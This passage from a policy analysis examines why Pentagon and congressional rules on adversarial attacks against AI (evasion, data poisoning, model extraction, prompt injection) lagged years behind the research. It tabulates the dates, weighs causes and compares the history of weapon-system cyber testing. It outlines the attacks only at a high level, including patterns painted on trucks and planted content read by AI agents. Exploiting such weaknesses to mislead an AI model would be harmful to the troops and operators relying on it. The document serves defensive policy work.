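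The law firm also finds that people who report problems would have weaker protection than contractors may hope. The department could not penalise someone for a good-faith report "on the basis of that report alone", so a company might worry that an official would use the reported flaw as a separate reason to end its contract. The Pentagon needs to be able to stop using a dangerous product, whoever reports the danger. But it could promise suppliers a fixed period to correct flaws they disclosed themselves, unless troops were at immediate risk.

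In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports extending until 2035 a law on sharing cyber threat information, arguing that sharing makes attacks slower and more expensive. It also opposes a change that would presume the government has broad rights in the technical data contractors deliver. Companies may therefore accept a reporting duty more readily if the Pentagon limits what it can do with their logs and model details. The House draft calls for procedures to protect proprietary information.

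Wiley's most practical warning is that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness in them could lead to a report. That would hurt testers most under a 30-day deadline, because getting access in the weeks before release is the easiest way for them to gain time. A narrow exception could let testers record flaws in an unfinished model without filing a formal report, as long as the supplier fixed or disclosed them before anyone used the model for real work.

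The advocacy group ARI complained that a draft of the 2027 act lacked "clear standards for how advanced AI systems are tested, evaluated, and deployed". Such standards would make incident reports more useful. If an office had recorded its detector's success rate against a known attack before fielding, it could tell whether a failure in the field was a new problem or one it had already accepted.

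## Why the rules have trailed the research

Any such standards would have to cover attacks that researchers have known about for years. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the message readable. They call it a misconception that the field began around 2014 with attacks on neural networks.

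### Four attacks and their dates

In the table, a requirement counts as binding if officials must do something about the attack, even if they only have to analyse it on paper or write a policy.

| Attack | First public demonstration | Earliest guidance | First binding requirement | Lag from demonstration to requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 2004 on spam filters, 2013 on neural networks | November 2024 (JSP 936) | November 2024 (JSP 936) | About 20 years, or 11 for neural networks |
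| Poisoning | Described by 2006 | 2023 (allied guidelines on secure AI development) | November 2024 (JSP 936) | About 18 years |
| Model extraction | By September 2016 | December 2024 (DoD Manual 5000.101) | December 2025 (section 1512) | About 9 years |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | 2023 (the same allied guidelines) | December 2025 (section 1512) | About 3 years |

The guidance dates are the least certain. An older or classified document may have mentioned any of these attacks first, so the true lags could be shorter. Cyber security agencies wrote the allied guidelines, which are not specific to armed forces. DoD Manual 5000.101 counts only as a mention, because its definition of extraction doesn't describe an attack.

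The research dates are approximate too. The date for poisoning comes from a paper by Barreno and others that sorted attacks into those made during training and those made afterwards. A working demonstration may have come later. For extraction, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) cites a blog post of 30 September 2016 about stealing models through their prediction services. Prompt injection is usually dated to September 2022, when users published examples of typed text overriding the instructions given to GPT-3. A few months later, researchers described the version that uses planted documents.

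A stricter definition of "binding" makes the lags longer. If only an act of Congress counts, no binding requirement covers evasion even after 22 years. If a rule must include a test and a pass mark, no binding rule covers any of the four attacks.

Governments seem to have dealt with the whole subject at about the same time, whatever the age of each attack. All four binding dates fall within 13 months of each other, while the demonstrations are spread over 18 years. The fall in lags from 20 years to 3 doesn't necessarily mean that governments are getting faster, because an attack discovered in 2022 can't yet have a lag of 20 years. A good explanation has to account for both the long wait before 2023 and the burst of rules after it.

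The American government was paying for research on these attacks about five years before its testers had to try one, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reported that Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, warned an intelligence and national security conference in September 2019 about altered inputs, backdoors and the recovery of training data. Matheny said that developers had built many current techniques "without intelligent adversaries in mind". DARPA had announced GARD by then, and IARPA started TrojAI a year later.

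### Slow drafting and missing defences

The simplest explanation is that departments take years to write a directive, while researchers publish in weeks. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in the two years before their survey, about 75 a year. The later count by Vassilev and colleagues works out at roughly 3,100 a year. The two counts probably used different search terms, but no department could revise a directive fast enough to keep up with either rate.

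In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe a related mismatch that they call the lifecycle paradox. Armed forces buy platforms over decades, but the software and models on board have to change within days or hours. The researchers work at fortiss, a German research institute that offers to help solve the problem, so they have some interest in stressing it, but their description fits the vehicle detector well. The drone may fly for 20 years, and the rules for buying it were written for a product that stays much the same.

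Slow drafting can explain a lag of two or three years, but hardly one of eleven. The Pentagon can act quickly. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's chief information officer signed new guidance on 31 August that took effect on 8 September. The guidance may have taken much longer to write. Still, a rule on attacks doesn't have to keep up with every paper. If the Pentagon had ordered testers in 2015 to try altered pictures on every image model, the order would still make sense today.

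Another explanation is that no general defence exists, so there is little to mandate. Published defences have failed under adaptive attack, which supports this explanation. If an official had made one of them compulsory, contractors would have had to pay for a defence that skilled attackers could beat.

The lack of a defence is a good explanation for the missing pass marks but a poor one for the missing tests, because officials can require a measurement without requiring a fix. Biggio and Roli describe a method, already several years old in 2017, of plotting a model's accuracy against attacks of increasing strength. The curve can change which model a buyer chooses, because the one that scores better on clean data may get worse faster under attack. A programme office could have asked two competing suppliers for that curve in 2017 without knowing how to make either model safe.

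### Many offices, few specialists

At least four parts of the Pentagon deal with adversarial attacks on AI. The chief information officer's organisation covers security controls, the chief digital and AI officer's covers AI test methods, the research and engineering office covers developmental testing, and DOT&E covers operational testing. Each has produced guidance, but gaps remain around evasion attacks that don't fit neatly under either security or performance.

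Kane and Chaudhry point out that the June memorandum named no office to carry out its assurance duties and directed no money to them. The Pentagon also expects suppliers to do part of the work. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). That is fair for flaws in a commercial language model, but the company can't test the agency's own filters and archive, and might reasonably assume that the agency has tested them.

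Congress may try to resolve some of this. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft included a section on reviewing and realigning the Pentagon's cybersecurity responsibilities. Depending on how the Pentagon interpreted "cybersecurity", the review could cover attacks on models or leave responsibility for them unchanged.

Skilled people are also scarce. Vincent reported that Mark Gorak, who manages resources for the Pentagon's cyber workforce, said in November 2026 that the department was short of 24,000 people in a workforce of about 240,000. That shortage of about 10 per cent covers 79 kinds of job, most of which have nothing to do with attacking AI. The figure doesn't measure how many people in the department could design an adversarial pattern or judge someone else's test of one. The shortage of those people may be much worse.

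Gorak plans to hire people by testing them on a cyber range instead of relying on their qualifications. This could suit AI red teaming, because a good attacker may have learned the skill in public contests. But a shortage of testers mainly limits how many tests the Pentagon can run, and a handful of specialists would have been enough to write the requirement.

The evidence on spending is seven years old. In 2019, Matheny estimated that less than 1 per cent of spending on AI development addressed these vulnerabilities. The estimate covered AI in general, not the Pentagon's budget. It is consistent with the subject having had low priority at the time, but it doesn't show whether the share has risen or fallen since.

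### Attacks that nobody reports

Officials may also have felt little urgency, because there is no well-documented public case of an enemy defeating a fielded military model with an adversarial pattern. The list of attacks in Section 1512 fits this explanation. It includes prompt injection and jailbreaks, which ordinary chatbot users had been demonstrating for three years, but omits evasion, which researchers had demonstrated for much longer, mostly in laboratories. Congress may have listed the attacks it had heard about. The burst of rules after 2023 also fits, since it followed the spread of language models through offices and homes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same years also brought more military AI to regulate.

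A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes a test in which the attackers rebooted a weapon system and its operators didn't suspect an attack, because the system often crashed by itself. In another test, the attackers worked undetected for several weeks. An attack on a vehicle detector that misses a few trucks on an ordinary day would be even harder to notice.

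Some users have started to worry before an incident happens. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to use AI agents that read data from network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) asked companies to help secure the agents, saying "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." Intruders can influence the data such agents would read, so the agents face much the same problem as the intelligence assistant but could do more damage.

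### The case for speed

The Pentagon's present leaders would say that the lag, which this section has so far explained as unintended, is a choice they have made and the right one.

The leadership's argument starts from competition. An opponent is adopting AI too, and a force that waits for complete assurance may meet an enemy that has already learned to use its tools. The January strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" as the smaller risk. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that the strategy also calls for officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". On this view, each review may look sensible by itself, but together the reviews leave troops with worse tools than the public can buy. The June memorandum, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace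 of AI adoption". The leadership doesn't reject security, and Hegseth has included "AI capabilities employed securely" in his description of responsible AI.

Some evidence supports the premises. Sofia and colleagues cite experience in Ukraine, where revising software quickly can affect battlefield results within months. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. But GAO traces part of the delay to programmes that started on a fast route with technology that wasn't ready. Removing test rules would not help those programmes, and early tests might have revealed the problem.

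A rough calculation shows when the case for speed is good. Suppose an army is at war and 100 enemy trucks pass each day. Analysts alone report 60 of them, and with the vehicle detector they report 90. A 60-day attack test that kept the detector out of use would cost:

30 × 60 = 1,800 reports

Now suppose that the army skips the test and the enemy puts a pattern on every truck. Analysts who rely on the detector report only 40. If the test would have led to a repair that kept the figure at 90, skipping it costs 50 reports for each day the pattern works. The army breaks even after:

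1,800 / 50 = 36 days

The army was right to skip the test only if it would notice the pattern and repair the detector within 36 days. Troops would probably notice an ordinary fault within that time, but an enemy would try to keep a deliberate attack hidden. The calculation is different in peacetime, because the army would miss few useful reports during a delay and the opponent loses little by waiting.

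The army can usually test the detector while using it, if analysts keep watching the whole picture until the results arrive. The calculation also assumes that it can't do both at once. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz each consider whether the June memorandum offers this kind of combination. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, and welcomes its plans for standard test methods and a test range. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits, but doubts that the administration will carry out the careful parts.

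Kane and Chaudhry agree with the leadership that many barriers should have been removed long ago, but they object to what followed. They argue that when evaluators have only 30 days, nobody maps how a model fails, and operators learn not to trust it and stop using it in the field, so rushing adoption would reduce it. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though the Barrier Removal Board could already waive rules that got in the way. Something other than test policy was evidently slowing those projects.

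Kane and Chaudhry's concern that operators will bypass a tool they distrust is harder to support with recent events. They report that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, so those operators weren't bypassing it. The opposite danger, which they also raise, seems more pressing. People defer too readily to a system that gives fluent answers with precise coordinates, and an opponent gains more by misleading a model people trust than one everybody double-checks.

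The rules lag partly because Congress, though it has also pushed for caution, shares the executive branch's preference for speed. Kraus points out that section 218 of the FY2026 NDAA creates an alternative test route for new software programmes to "enhance agility". In section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

### How weapon systems got cyber tests

GAO's 2018 audit describes a similar delay at the Pentagon in securing the computers inside aircraft, ships and missiles, and most of its account would also apply to AI.

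| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1991 | The National Research Council warned that society was becoming more vulnerable to attacks on computer systems |
| 1996 | GAO reported that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems, many of them supporting critical functions such as weapons |
| 2007 and 2013 | The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, warned about dependence on software and then about weapons as targets |
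| August 2014 | A Pentagon memorandum required operational tests of major weapon systems to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats |
| 2015 | The Pentagon added cyber attack to a mandatory survivability requirement, and Congress ordered an evaluation of every weapon system by the end of 2019 |
| 2017 | The main acquisition instruction made cybersecurity a requirement for all programmes |

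Binding tests came 23 years after the first warning in the table and 18 years after GAO reported real intrusions. The lag for attacks on neural networks was shorter, at 11 years measured from 2013, and the first rule came before any well-documented attack in war. The comparison is loose, because the 1991 warning was very general and the 2024 AI requirement is narrow, but it does not support the idea that the Pentagon has been unusually slow with AI.

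The audit also helps explain how a whole field can go untested. Test officials told GAO that until about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cyber assessments. Their systems had no cybersecurity requirements, so the offices thought nobody should evaluate the systems on cybersecurity. The office in charge of the vehicle detector could make the same argument against testing it on painted trucks. The Pentagon still ordered the cyber tests, even though responsibility was split then too and there were already too few cyber staff, so neither problem makes a rule impossible.

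Testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the major programmes they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two people gained access to a weapon system within an hour and full control within a day. Some programme officials dismissed such results as unrealistic because the testers had more information than an enemy would. The test organisations answered that this extra access makes up for testers having far less time and money than a real enemy. Researchers and sceptics are having the same argument about white-box attacks on AI.

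Some delay was arguably right. Several officials told GAO that the Pentagon would need time, and possibly some "missteps", to learn what works for weapons. Early rules can fit badly. One programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days, although fully testing a patch on a complex weapon can take months. The Pentagon had designed its security controls for office computers and had not yet specified how to adapt them for weapons. An AI rule written in 2018 might have demanded resistance to tiny changes in pixel values, and contractors would have spent years on a threat that matters less than physical changes such as paint.

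This is a good reason to be slow in prescribing methods, but a weaker reason to delay a duty to test, because the Pentagon ordered cyber tests in 2014 while it was still working out how to secure weapons, and learned the size of the problem from those tests. It also had a way to describe attackers without specifying their techniques. The department sorts cyber opponents into four levels, from "nascent", with little organised ability, to "advanced", able to run long and complex operations. Officials could write similar levels for attacks on models, and testers could change their techniques every year.

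GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably has an entire generation of systems designed without enough attention to cybersecurity, and that adding security late costs more. It is also likely to cost more for a detector whose contract gives the army no right to the weights.

Gaps remained even after the Pentagon had cybersecurity rules. A 2021 follow-up audit by GAO found more cyber testing, but some weapon contracts still had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. Defense One's *Several Pentagon IT programs still lack a cyber strategy, watchdog finds* (2024) reports that some of the department's business systems still lacked approved cyber strategies, which had been required since 2014. If AI followed the same course from its first test requirement in December 2024, some contracts would still have no requirements covering attacks on models in 2031.

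Cybersecurity reached weapon programmes partly through the 2015 survivability requirement in JCIDS, the joint requirements process that Hegseth has since abolished. Anyone who wants evasion attacks covered in a programme's first document will have to get them included in whatever the services and the new forums use instead.

### What new law can change

The explanations lead to different expectations about the laws now in force or under debate.

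| If the main cause is | New law should |
|---|---|
| Slow drafting | Help at first, because a deadline forces a first version, but each new kind of attack reopens the gap |
| No general defence | Produce tests and reports, but few fixed pass marks |
| Split responsibility | Help a great deal if it names one official, and very little otherwise |
| Few public attacks | Help if it makes units report failures, since officials would then have cases to point to |
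| Too few staff and too little money | Help only after Congress has paid for people and they have learned the work |
| A deliberate choice of speed | Change little, because officials can comply narrowly |
| Immature methods | Make little difference, because the gap narrows as methods improve |

The first results fit the less hopeful rows. The June 2026 deadline for the section 1512 policy passed with no public sign of the policy. According to the Washington Examiner, on 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification for contractors, due to begin in November, and started a review meant to reduce the burden while preserving security. Under section 1513, the department must build its AI security framework on that certification. Vincent reports that even the Banks-Gillibrand bill would combine its reporting duties with voluntary guidance.

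Kraus expects the same attitude to affect section 1533, and warns that the assessment framework may emphasize safety less than the text of the law suggests. But he finds that Congress and the Pentagon broadly agree on protecting AI from cyber attack. If he is right, rules on stolen weights and planted instructions could arrive fairly soon, because those threats look like cybersecurity, while a rule on painted trucks could take much longer.

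Low urgency probably explains most of the long wait before 2023, since it fits both the timing of the rules and the choice of attacks in section 1512. The preference for speed explains more of what has happened since January 2026. The framework due by 1 June 2027 will help test these explanations. If it comes out on time and names attacks, attacker levels and an official who must act on a failure, then drafting and divided responsibility were the obstacles, and a statute was enough to overcome them. If it comes out on time but mainly measures how fast the department adopts new models, the obstacle is the policy itself, and Congress would have to write the attack test into the law.
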